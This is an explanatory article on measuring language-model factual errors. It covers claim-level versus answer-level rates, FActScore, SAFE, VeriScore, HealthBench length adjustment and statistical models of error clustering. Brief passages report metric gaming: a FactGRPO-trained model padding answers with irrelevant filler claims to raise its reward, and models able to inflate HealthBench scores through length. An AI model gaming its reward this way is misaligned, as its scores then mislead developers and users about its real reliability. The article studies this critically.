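# From claim-level errors to the reliability of whole AI answers

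## What are claim-level and answer-level error rates?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, sometimes make false statements, which researchers call factual errors or hallucinations. A model's claim-level error rate is the share of its statements that are wrong, pooled across all its answers. Its answer-level failure rate is the share of its answers that fall short of a stated requirement, such as containing no major error. Most published scores for long answers are claim-level, but someone about to act on an answer usually needs the answer-level rate, and the two can differ greatly for the same model.

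An *answer* is the whole text a model returns for one request (many papers say "response"). A *claim* is a short statement from an answer that someone can judge true or false on its own.

### Why evaluators split answers into claims

The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is either right or wrong, but a page of text usually contains both correct and incorrect claims. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies written by ChatGPT and two other systems. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts supported by Wikipedia with unsupported ones. So even a sentence is too large a unit for a yes-or-no verdict. A rule that passes only wholly correct text also discards much of what an evaluator wants to know. In the paper's opening illustration, one biography has two thirds of its facts supported and another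 has a tenth, but this rule gives both a score of zero.

People often miss errors when they read AI answers. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Their first readers, a mix of medical professionals, students in training and AI researchers, rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. Medical experts and fact-checkers later ruled on the sections where there was some disagreement. Even when reading section by section, a single first reader caught only about a fifth of the sections that were finally labeled as having an error. Among answers of three or more sections that readers had rated fully accurate overall, most had an error in at least one section. The experts and fact-checkers also disagreed among themselves a good deal, so some of the final labels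 may be wrong, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by disagreement alone. Readers can still miss errors when an answer is split into separate statements, but they can look up each statement instead of relying on a general impression.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes most work on long answers as still following the same routine of splitting, searching and verifying. It objects that a flat list of separate checks cannot represent order or grouping. That objection seems fair, since a recipe with two steps swapped could score 100% if each step is correct on its own.

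### One short answer, worked through

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the model returns this (invented) answer:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and in 1911 she won the Physics prize again, for discovering radium and polonium. Her life remains an inspiration.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that model, includes the full instructions for a typical checking procedure. First, a model lists the factual claims in the answer, each as one self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns, and leaves out repeats and anything irrelevant to the question. The remark about inspiration is dropped at this step because no search could confirm or refute it. Then a model with a web browser takes the claims in batches of ten, together with the original question and answer,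 runs up to three searches on each claim, and labels it true, false or unsure. People can also do both steps, as they did for Min and colleagues at a cost of about $4 per biography. The person or model that assigns the labels is called the *grader*.

| Extracted claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a physicist. | True |
| Marie Curie was a chemist. | True |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | True |
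| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | True |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | True |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics. | False (it was the Chemistry prize) |
| Marie Curie received a Nobel Prize in 1911 for discovering radium and polonium. | True |

One claim in seven is wrong, an error rate of about 14%.

Even in this small example, the error count depends on how the claims are worded. If the last claim had read "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering radium and polonium", the same mistake would have counted twice. The count also depends on how the grader treats claims it cannot settle. Min and colleagues count a fact as supported only if Wikipedia supports it, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts against the model, whereas OpenAI's instructions separate "unsure" from "false". Extracting the claims from an answer seems to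 go well, at least with recent models. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of a small sample, 410 claims from 15 answers, in which one claim misstated the answer it came from and three claims were missing from the lists.

### From claims to whole answers

The claim-level error rate, *p*, is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of claims checked. Factual precision is 1 − *p*, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. In the Curie answer, *p* is 1/7 and factual precision is 6/7, or about 86%.

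An evaluator can calculate an error rate over many answers by pooling all the claims and dividing the number of wrong ones by the total, or by calculating a rate for each answer and averaging the rates, as Min and colleagues do with precision. The two methods agree when all answers contain the same number of claims, but can differ a lot otherwise. Suppose one answer has 5 claims, one of them wrong, and another has 45 claims, none wrong. Pooling gives an error rate of 2%, while averaging gives 10% because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

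The answer-level failure rate is the share of answers that fail a stated requirement, so it depends on what that requirement is. OpenAI's publications use different ones. The GPT-5 system card counts answers that contain at least one *major* incorrect claim. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports the share of ChatGPT answers with no errors at all, which was 93.9% with web search and 88.0% without. It adds that claim-level error rates are far lower than answer-level ones because most answers contain many claims. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also counts any error, under the name "response-level hallucination rate", but only in conversations where users had already reported a mistake. These figures are all answer-level, but they differ too much in what they measure to be read as a trend.

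A *usable answer* meets the requirement its user has stated for the decision at hand. The same Curie answer, with the same factual precision, is usable for someone who only wants to know where she was born but not for someone writing the label under her 1911 medal.

### Two models with the same factual precision

Suppose two models each give 100 answers, every answer contains 20 claims, and a perfect grader finds 40 wrong claims for each model. Both models then have a claim-level error rate of 2% (40 out of 2,000 claims) and a factual precision of 98%.

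Model A makes one error in each of 40 answers, and its other 60 answers are error-free. Model B makes ten errors in each of 4 answers, and its other 96 answers are error-free.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims | 40 | 40 |
| Factual precision | 98% | 98% |
| Answers with any error | 40 | 4 |
| Error-free answers | 60% | 96% |
| Answers with at most one error | 100% | 96% |

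For a user who needs an error-free answer, A fails two times in five and B fails one time in twenty-five. If the 40 errors instead filled two answers completely, 98 of the 100 answers would be error-free. So for answers of this length, 98% factual precision is compatible with anywhere from 60% to 98% of answers being error-free.

In the last row of the table, A does better instead. If a user can accept one error per answer, perhaps because a colleague will check the text, all of A's answers are usable but four of B's are not. Factual precision cannot show which model is more reliable, because that depends on the user's requirement.

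Readers may not notice that B's bad answers are half wrong, so we can't assume that these answers matter less because their errors are obvious. Cecil and Freedman found several longer medical answers that readers had rated fully accurate even though more than half of their sections contained errors.

The two rates can also rank real models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, o3 has a slightly smaller share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a larger share of answers with a major error.

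Four things are needed to get from the claim-level rate to the share of usable answers:

- **Error rate.** If model A made 20 errors instead of 40, still one to an answer, 80% of its answers would be error-free.
- **Length.** Cut A's 2,000 claims into 400 answers of five claims each, and 40 single errors spoil only a tenth of them. The error rate is still 2%.
- **Clustering**, the tendency of errors to fall together in some answers instead of spreading evenly. This is the whole difference between A and B.
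- **Severity**, meaning how much harm or loss an error causes to the user's purpose. If only ten of A's 40 errors would matter to a given user, 90 of its answers are usable to that user.

A factual precision score gives the first of these, and answer length is easy to publish alongside it. Measuring clustering and severity takes more work, because someone has to record which answer each wrong claim came from and judge how it would have affected the reader.

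### Who needs which rate

For a developer comparing two versions of a model, the claim-level rate is a sensible tool. A hundred answers yield 2,000 labels instead of 100 verdicts, and the rate registers partial improvement: an answer that goes from ten errors to five still fails a strict requirement, but the developer would like to know about it. (The 2,000 labels are worth less than they look if errors cluster.)

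A clinician reading a single answer cannot average over a hundred answers. She needs to know the chance that this one contains an error that would change the treatment, and she cannot get that from a precision of 98%. A lawyer about to file a brief has much the same problem, since one invented precedent among thirty real ones may be enough to ruin the brief. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety documentation, reports two rates for a separate set of medical, legal and financial questions: the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult, and warns that the rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

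For an official, the requirement may come from policy. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, describe a testing tool that grew out of work on public-sector applications at GovTech, a Singapore government technology agency. To score accuracy, the tool checks each claim and marks the whole answer inaccurate if any claim is unsupported. This rule doesn't determine how many inaccurate answers an agency should accept. Tan and colleagues say there is no single best threshold, since the same accuracy score may be enough for a low-risk use but too low for a high-risk one.

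Engineers have long faced the same question about ordinary programs, and the field of software reliability tries to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1996 handbook, defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a given time in a given environment. The field distinguishes faults from failures, though people often call both "bugs". A *fault* is a defect in a system. A *failure* is an occasion in use when the system does not do what is required. A program can carry a fault for years without failing if nobody gives it the input that triggers the defect. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argued in 2000 that reliability has to be a probability because nobody knows which faults remain or which inputs will come next.

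In these terms, an answer that does not meet its user's requirement is a failure, and whatever in the model led to it is the fault. A wrong claim is a failure only if the requirement rules it out. The wrong Nobel Prize in the Curie answer is a failure for the person writing the medal's label, but not for the person who wanted her birthplace.

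## What do current long-form factuality scores measure?

The best-known factuality scores for long answers come from FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, three methods published in 2023 and 2024. Each method labels the claims in an answer, scores the answer from those labels, and averages the scores over all answers. The result is the average share of supported claims, sometimes adjusted for how much the model wrote. It is useful for ranking models, but it does not show how many answers contain an error.

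### FActScore

FActScore is the score that Min and colleagues designed for their biographies. If an answer contains *T* claims and the reference source supports *S* of them, the answer's factual precision is

> *P* = *S* / *T*

and the model's FActScore is the mean of *P* over its answers. Refusals don't count. ChatGPT declined to write about 14% of the biographies, which presumably raised its score. Every claim has the same weight, however much or little it matters to the reader.

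Precision alone rewards a model for writing very little. As *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, an answer with one fact, a correct one, would score 100% and beat a long answer with 99% of its facts right. The code that Min (2023) released alongside the paper therefore multiplies precision by a penalty when an answer has ten claims or fewer:

> penalty = exp(1 − 10/*T*) if *T* ≤ 10, otherwise 1

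The length penalty multiplies precision by 1 for an answer with ten claims, 0.37 for five and about 0.0001 for one. The Marie Curie answer in the previous section had seven claims, six of them correct, so the penalty cuts its precision from 86% to 56%. Above ten claims, length has no effect. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores in 2023, although GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the score with the number of facts and the share of requests answered.

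### SAFE, VeriScore and the target count K

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024, together with a set of test prompts called LongFact. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which cover objects and concepts from 38 topics. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes how SAFE checks each claim after splitting up an answer. A language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense by itself, checks that it is relevant, and writes search queries. SAFE then runs the queries on Google, and the model decides whether the results support the claim.

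Results on LongFact usually appear as F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of how much the answer contains. The evaluator picks a target number *K* of supported claims and calculates

> *R*<sub>K</sub> = min(*S*/*K*, 1)
>
> F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R*<sub>K</sub> / (*P* + *R*<sub>K</sub>), or 0 if *S* = 0

*R*<sub>K</sub> is called recall, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. The name "recall" overstates what *R*<sub>K</sub> measures, because any *K* supported claims give full recall, even trivial ones. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* instead scores answers on whether they include specific content, and deducts more for contradicting it than for leaving it out.

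The score depends heavily on *K*. *HalluLens* (2025) cites LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with *K* = 64 but 66.4 with *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with *K* = 64. Those two numbers are consistent with about 40 supported claims per answer, so Haiku probably lost points for being brief. The test prompts also encourage long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), a training method whose main score is F1@100, follows SAFE in ​asking for as many details and examples as possible in every prompt.

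VeriScore addresses problems with the first step, extracting the claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE turned nearly everything into a claim, including personal opinions and the statement that 3.2 is a number. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could plausibly confirm or refute, retrieves up to ten Google results for each, and has a model label the claim as supported or unsupported. It then calculates F1@K for each answer and averages the results within each type of task. *K* is the median number of claims per answer across all the models compared.

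Claims that VeriScore labels "unsupported" are often not wrong. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, which supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. So 1 − *P* could be several times the share of false claims, and is not an error rate in the sense of the previous section.

### Which scores researchers use now

Researchers still use all three methods, usually with newer models as graders. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main score, with GPT-5 extracting and labeling the claims, but sets *K* to the median number of *supported* claims. *FactCorrector* (2026), which is about correcting errors in finished answers, uses the same formulas for precision, recall and F1@K. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds FActScore with freely available models.

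*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five training methods meant to make models more accurate. Three of these score claims from long answers, and their original papers each used a different metric (FActScore, SAFE's F1@100 or VeriScore). With so many variants in use, "F1@K" scores from two papers can measure different things. OpenAI's system cards mostly report plain error rates for claims or answers instead of these scores.

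### Why models A and B get the same score

Models A and B from the previous section both made 40 errors in 100 answers of 20 claims, A with one error to a bad answer and B with ten. Their mean precision is

> Model A: (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.98
>
> Model B: (96 × 1 + 4 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.98

FActScore's penalty doesn't apply, since every answer has more than ten claims. With *K* = 20, each answer has exactly *K* claims, so precision, recall and F1@K are all equal, and both models score 0.98 again. VeriScore would also use *K* = 20, because it sets *K* to the median number of claims.

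This is not a coincidence of the numbers. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula for F1@K simplifies to

> F1@K = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

For answers of equal length, each error lowers the average score by the same amount. Ten errors in one answer therefore lower it as much as one error in each of ten answers, so the average doesn't show whether errors are clustered.

A smaller *K* restores a little of the difference between the two models' scores. With *K* = 10, A scores 0.990 and B scores 0.987. But this difference is tiny given that 60% of A's answers are error-free, compared with 96% of B's, and it favors A, the worse choice for a user who needs answers without errors.

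The missing information is often sitting in the evaluator's files. Min's code returns the verdict on every claim, grouped by answer, along with the average score. Anyone who has run it could count the answers with no unsupported claims at no extra cost. (With VeriScore's labels the count would be much too harsh, given how many unsupported claims are merely unconfirmed.)

### Pooling claims or averaging answers

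FActScore and VeriScore both average the scores of individual answers instead of pooling all the claims, although Lage and Ostermann describe FActScore as if it were pooled. When answers vary in length, choosing between averaging and pooling can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models C and D each give one answer with 10 claims and one with 90.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 10-claim answer | 3 | 0 |
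| Errors in the 90-claim answer | 0 | 9 |
| Pooled error rate | 3% | 9% |
| Averaged error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Answers with any error | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

C has a lower error rate than D when we pool the claims from all answers, but a higher one when we calculate a rate for each answer and average them. Both have the same share of error-free answers. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is wrong. The averaged rate is the chance that a claim is wrong if we first pick an answer at random and then pick a claim from it. Picking an answer first is closer to what a reader does, but a reader usually relies on more than one claim.

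The difference also matters when estimating errors per answer from published figures. Model D has an averaged error rate of 5% and a mean length of 50 claims, which suggests 2.5 errors per answer, but it makes 4.5. For Model C, the same calculation gives 7.5 errors instead of 1.5. Only the pooled rate gives the right number when multiplied by mean length.

### How much the scoring choices matter

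Amatya and colleagues compared the five training methods by applying each to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scoring the long answers with VeriScore. They used about 490 requests for biographies and 250 other factual instructions. None of the methods improved much on the original model, and scoring choices often had larger effects than the training.

The claim lists are unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers got identical lists both times. Averaging over hundreds of answers can cancel out much of this noise. The noise matters more when judging a single answer, because one claim that appears in only one of the two lists can decide whether the answer passes.

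Many supported claims were also irrelevant to the request. Amatya and colleagues call these *filler claims* and found them in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method that writes long answers. One model, asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information, then explained what garden designers do. The answer still scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual-precision part of the model's training reward.

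Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other instructions. These drops are probably too large, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels they reviewed. But irrelevant claims do seem to inflate precision, and automation may have made this worse. The human graders behind the original FActScore could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the arithmetic in that paper works only if such facts counted against the model. The automated version only classifies each fact as true or false.

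The treatment of answers with no claims affects scores the most. FAITH, one of the five methods, trains on short quiz answers, and the model it produced often replied to requests for long text with a word or two. VeriScore found no claims to check in most of these replies and gave those a precision of zero, so the model's mean precision on the non-biography instructions was 0.101. Leaving out the answers with no claims raises it to 0.781, which would be the highest of any model in the comparison. Min's FActScore code leaves such answers out, though its length penalty would still reduce the score of a one-claim answer to almost zero.

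Finally, VeriScore's *K* depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for the same answers, setting *K* to the median from each of several groups of models. On biographies, the untrained model scored 0.442 with *K* = 5 and 0.331 with *K* = 29. The ranking of the models that write long answers stayed the same, but one method's small, statistically significant gain over the untrained model disappeared when *K* rose from 20 to 23. An F1@K score reported without *K* is close to meaningless, and scores are hard to compare across papers even when *K* is reported.

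### The length adjustment for HealthBench

HealthBench is a public test of how well models answer health questions. It scores each answer against a list of criteria, so it measures more than factual accuracy. It tends to favor long answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion. Precision has the opposite bias, which is why FActScore penalizes short answers.

OpenAI gives this as the reason for adjusting the scores in its GPT-6 Astra system card. It adds that needlessly long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and that a model could raise its score through length without becoming safer or more helpful. The adjustment is a straight line:

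> adjusted score = raw score − *c* × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, shorter ones gain points, and answers of exactly that length keep the same score. On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty *c* is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (which covers clinicians' tasks), 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus.

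GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional average 3,185 characters, so the length adjustment lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-5.6 Terra has a higher raw score than Astra, 58.7 to 56.9, but its answers are about 500 characters longer. After adjustment, Astra leads 58.3 to 57.0.

This seems a sensible way to discourage padding, but it is a poor substitute for measuring reliability because the deduction depends only on length. An extra paragraph of correct advice lowers the score as much as an equally long one with a wrong dose, unless one of the criteria happens to cover the dose. The penalty is also almost twenty times larger on HealthBench Hard than on HealthBench Consensus. Hard questions may well produce more errors, but OpenAI presents these rates as corrections for answer length, not estimates of risk. There is also no reason to expect the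 chance of an error-free answer to fall by the same number of points with each added paragraph. If every paragraph carries some risk, the chance falls by a proportion each time, at a rate that depends on the model's error rate and how its errors cluster.

### What the scores are good for

One argument for claim-level scores is their low cost. Min's 2023 documentation gives an estimate of about $1 per 100 sentences. A ChatGPT biography in the original test had about eight sentences, so it would cost around 8 cents to score, compared with $4 for human graders. More careful methods are slower. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, for an average answer of 14 sentences, and describes this as impractical on a large scale. VeriScore still takes far less work than having a person check 23 claims.

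The scores are also useful for telling models apart. Lage and Ostermann rescored biographies from ten models using open graders instead of the original ones. Every model's score fell, with GPT-4's dropping from 73.1 to 50.1. But the models ranked in the same order as with the original ChatGPT grader, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.99. The ranking may be all a developer needs to choose between two models, but a user who wants to know how often GPT-4 gets things wrong has scores from two versions of the same test that differ by 23 points.

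Developers can also use the scores in training. FactAlign, for instance, treats an answer as a good example when its F1@100 is above the model's own average. When Amatya and colleagues retested the released FactAlign model, it scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it started from, and it made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

But training can also exploit a score's weaknesses. The Diego Suarez answer came from a model trained with FactGRPO, another of the five methods, and Amatya and colleagues found that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims. Mean precision and F1@20 also don't capture how errors cluster, so training on them doesn't reward turning model A into model B, even though B gives far more error-free answers.

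## How do error rate, length and correlation combine?

If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim doesn't change the chance that others are wrong, an answer of *n* claims is error-free with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the claim-level error rate. At an error rate of 2%, an answer of 50 claims has a 36% chance of being error-free. But errors in the same answer are probably related, in which case more than 80% of such answers could be error-free at the same error rate.

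### Independent errors

The first claim is right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, the second has the same chance of being right whatever happened to the first, so both are right with probability (1 − *p*)². Each further claim multiplies the result by 1 − *p* again:

> P(no error) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>

The approximation is close when *p* is small. This table gives the share of error-free answers under independence:

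| Error rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The product *np* is the average number of errors per answer, and it largely determines the share of answers that are error-free. Error rates of 1% with 100 claims, 2% with 50 and 5% with 20 all average one error per answer and leave a little over a third of answers error-free.

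The formula also gives the length at which the error-free share falls to some level *s*:

> *n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies this equation to tasks with many steps and shows that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. For claims, the share of error-free answers falls to half at 34 claims if the error rate is 2%, 69 if it is 1%, and 138 if it is 0.5%. Raising factual precision from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of answer that a model gets entirely right half the time.

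### Answers of different lengths

Real answers vary in length, so the error-free share is an average over all the lengths that occur:

> P(no error) = sum over *n* of P(length = *n*) × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Using the mean length in place of each answer's actual length usually underestimates the share of answers that are error-free. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 claims and half have 90, and every claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. Then 82% of the short answers and 16% of the long ones are error-free, or 49% overall. Using the mean length of 50 claims gives only 36%.

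The reason is the shape of the curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Taking 40 claims from one 50-claim answer and adding them to another helps the shorter answer more than it hurts the longer one. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

The calculation assumes the same error rate at every length. If the short answers had an error rate of 10% and the long ones 1.1%, the pooled rate would still be 2%, but every answer would average one error and about 36% would be error-free, which matches the estimate from the mean length. If the long answers have the higher rate, the mean length understates the error-free share by more than it does when the rates are equal.

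### What the error rate alone allows

Without independence, *p* and *n* only give a range. Suppose every answer has *n* claims, so that the average number of errors per answer is *np*. An answer that isn't error-free contains at least one error, so the share of such answers can't exceed *np*. It also contains at most *n* errors, so the share can't be less than *p*. Therefore

> max(0, 1 − *np*) ≤ P(no error) ≤ 1 − *p*

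With *p* = 2% and *n* = 20, these bounds give the 60% to 98% range from the first section, with model A at the bottom. With *n* = 50, the range is 0% to 98%, so a model with the same factual precision might never give an error-free answer or might nearly always give one.

The share of error-free answers can be lower than it would be if errors were independent. Independent errors would leave 67% of 20-claim answers error-free, but model A gets only 60%, because its errors are spread more evenly across answers than they would be by chance. I doubt this happens much in practice.

 

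### Giving each answer its own error rate

A standard way to model clustering is to let the error rate vary between answers. In the *beta-binomial model*, each answer first gets its own error rate θ, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Each claim in that answer is then wrong with probability θ, independently of the others. The average error rate is

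> *p* = α / (α + β)

Two claims from the same answer are both wrong with probability equal to the mean of θ², which is *p*² plus the variance of θ. Their correlation is therefore the variance of θ divided by *p*(1 − *p*). For a beta distribution this works out as

> ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the claims in one answer are in being right or wrong. At ρ = 0 all answers have the same error rate, and at ρ = 1 every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

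The chance of an error-free answer is the mean of (1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals a product of *n* fractions:

> P(no error) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

The first fraction is 1 − *p*. Each later one is the chance that the next claim is right given that all the earlier ones were. These chances rise because a run of correct claims is evidence that the answer has a low error rate. If *p* = 2% and ρ = 0.1, then α = 0.18 and β = 8.82, so the fractions start at 8.82/9 = 0.980 and reach 57.82/58 = 0.997 by the fiftieth claim. Their product is 0.706, so 71% of 50-claim answers are error-free, about twice the share under independence.

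With *p* fixed at 2%, the error-free share depends on length and correlation as follows:

| Claims per answer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 69% | 80% | 89% |
| 50 | 36% | 44% | 71% | 86% |
| 100 | 13% | 25% | 63% | 83% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between claims nearly doubles the share of 100-claim answers that have no errors. Long answers contain many pairs of claims, so the effect of a weak correlation within each pair adds up.

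Clustering raises the error-free share because the total number of errors is fixed. A hundred answers of 50 claims with a 2% error rate contain 100 errors on average. Under independence, these errors fall in about 64 of the answers. At ρ = 0.3 they fall in about 14, so each bad answer contains far more of them:

| ρ | Error-free | At most four errors | Ten or more errors | Average errors in an answer with any |
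|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 44% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 93.7% | 3.5% | 6.9 |

As with models A and B, clustering helps a reader who needs an error-free answer but hurts one who can tolerate a few errors (here, four).

Even when *p*, *n* and ρ are fixed, the share of error-free answers depends on how error rates are distributed across answers, and the beta distribution is an assumption. With *p* = 2%, *n* = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives an error-free share of 71%. If 17% of answers have an error rate of 11.8% and the rest are perfect, the share is 83%. If one answer in 500 is entirely wrong and all the others have an error rate of 1.8%, the correlation is still about 0.1, but the share is only 40%. An evaluator who can count error-free answers directly needs the model only for lengths or requirements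 that the test didn't cover.

### The same problem in chip manufacturing

Chip makers ran into the same problem in the 1960s. A chip without spare parts works only if all its components do, and the *yield* is the share of chips free of defects. If chips average λ defects and the defects are independent, the yield is e<sup>−λ</sup>, which is the approximation above with λ = *np*. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev report in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* that B. T. Murphy found in 1964 that this formula was far too pessimistic for large chips. It was too pessimistic because defects cluster on the wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut the chips. *Design Verification & Testing*, a set of course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, illustrates the effect with a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 are good when the defects are scattered and 17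 when they are clustered.

The usual remedy is to let the average number of defects vary from chip to chip according to a gamma distribution, which is similar to a beta distribution but has no upper limit. The number of defects per chip then follows a *negative binomial* distribution, and the yield is

> (1 + λ/*a*)<sup>−*a*</sup>

A small *a* means strong clustering, and as *a* grows the formula approaches e<sup>−λ</sup>. Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values of *a* of about 0.3 to 7. They also show that the beta-binomial model turns into this one, with *a* equal to α, when *n* is large and *p* is small. For the 50-claim answers above, with λ = 1, the chip formula gives error-free shares of 45%, 71% and 86% at correlations of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, almost the same as the beta-binomial results.

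The choice of formula makes little difference for simple chips but a large one for complex chips. In a calculated example from the same paper, a chip with 256,000 components has a yield of 97.4% if defects are independent and 97.6% if they cluster. With 64 million components, the yields are 0.1% and 49%.

Tegethoff and Chen (1995), in *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's*, compared both formulas with production data for four Hewlett-Packard circuit boards. The yields predicted by the independence formula were 50%, 44%, 10% and 32% of the actual yields. Those predicted by the clustered model, with *a* = 0.4, were 98%, 105%, 98% and 65%. However, Tegethoff and Chen had estimated *a* from the first and third boards, so only the second and fourth were independent tests. The model did well on the second board, which resembled the first and third, and less well on the fourth, a simpler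 board that they thought had a smaller *a*, meaning stronger clustering. An estimate of clustering from biographies might transfer just as poorly to legal questions.

They also treated only solder defects as clustered, because faulty components and assembly mistakes seemed to occur independently. They calculated a separate yield for each group of defects and multiplied the yields. An evaluator could do the same with errors in AI answers if, for example, invented citations cluster but wrong dates occur independently.

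### Hard answers and contagious errors

Some answers are harder throughout, perhaps because the language model has little information about the subject, so errors can cluster in them. The beta-binomial model describes this case and does not depend on the order of the claims. But one error can also make the next more likely. A language model that gets a scientist's birth year wrong may then give the wrong age for every later event in her life.

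A two-state Markov chain, in which each claim's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the previous claim was wrong, is a simple way to describe contagious errors. Let *u* be the chance of an error after a correct claim, and *v* the chance of an error after a wrong one. In the long run, the chain must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it, so (1 − *p*)*u* = *p*(1 − *v*), and

> *p* = *u* / (1 − *v* + *u*)

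If the first claim is wrong with probability *p*, an answer is error-free when that claim is right and no error follows any of the first *n* − 1 claims:

> P(no error) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

When *v* = *u*, this formula reduces to the independence formula. With *u* = 1% and *v* = 51%, the overall error rate is 2%, and 59.9% of 50-claim answers are error-free, compared with 36% if errors were independent at the same rate.

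This contagion doubles the number of errors and leaves the share of error-free answers almost unchanged, so it would be odd to call it an advantage. A model with the same 1% chance of an error after a correct claim, but no contagion, has an overall error rate of 1%, and 60.5% of its answers are error-free. Clustering improves the error-free share only in comparisons that hold the total number of errors fixed. Readers are likely to make that comparison when they see a published error rate, but a developer who removes the contagion will see the error rate halve without many more answers becoming error-free.

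The two explanations also give different predictions for longer answers. A beta-binomial model with *p* = 2% and ρ = 0.05 gives an error-free share of 61% at 50 claims, about the same as in the Markov chain. At 200 claims it gives 39%, but the Markov chain gives 13%. In the beta-binomial model, long error-free answers come mostly from the easy questions, where errors are unlikely even in a long answer. In the Markov chain, a claim that follows a correct one always has a 1% chance of being wrong.

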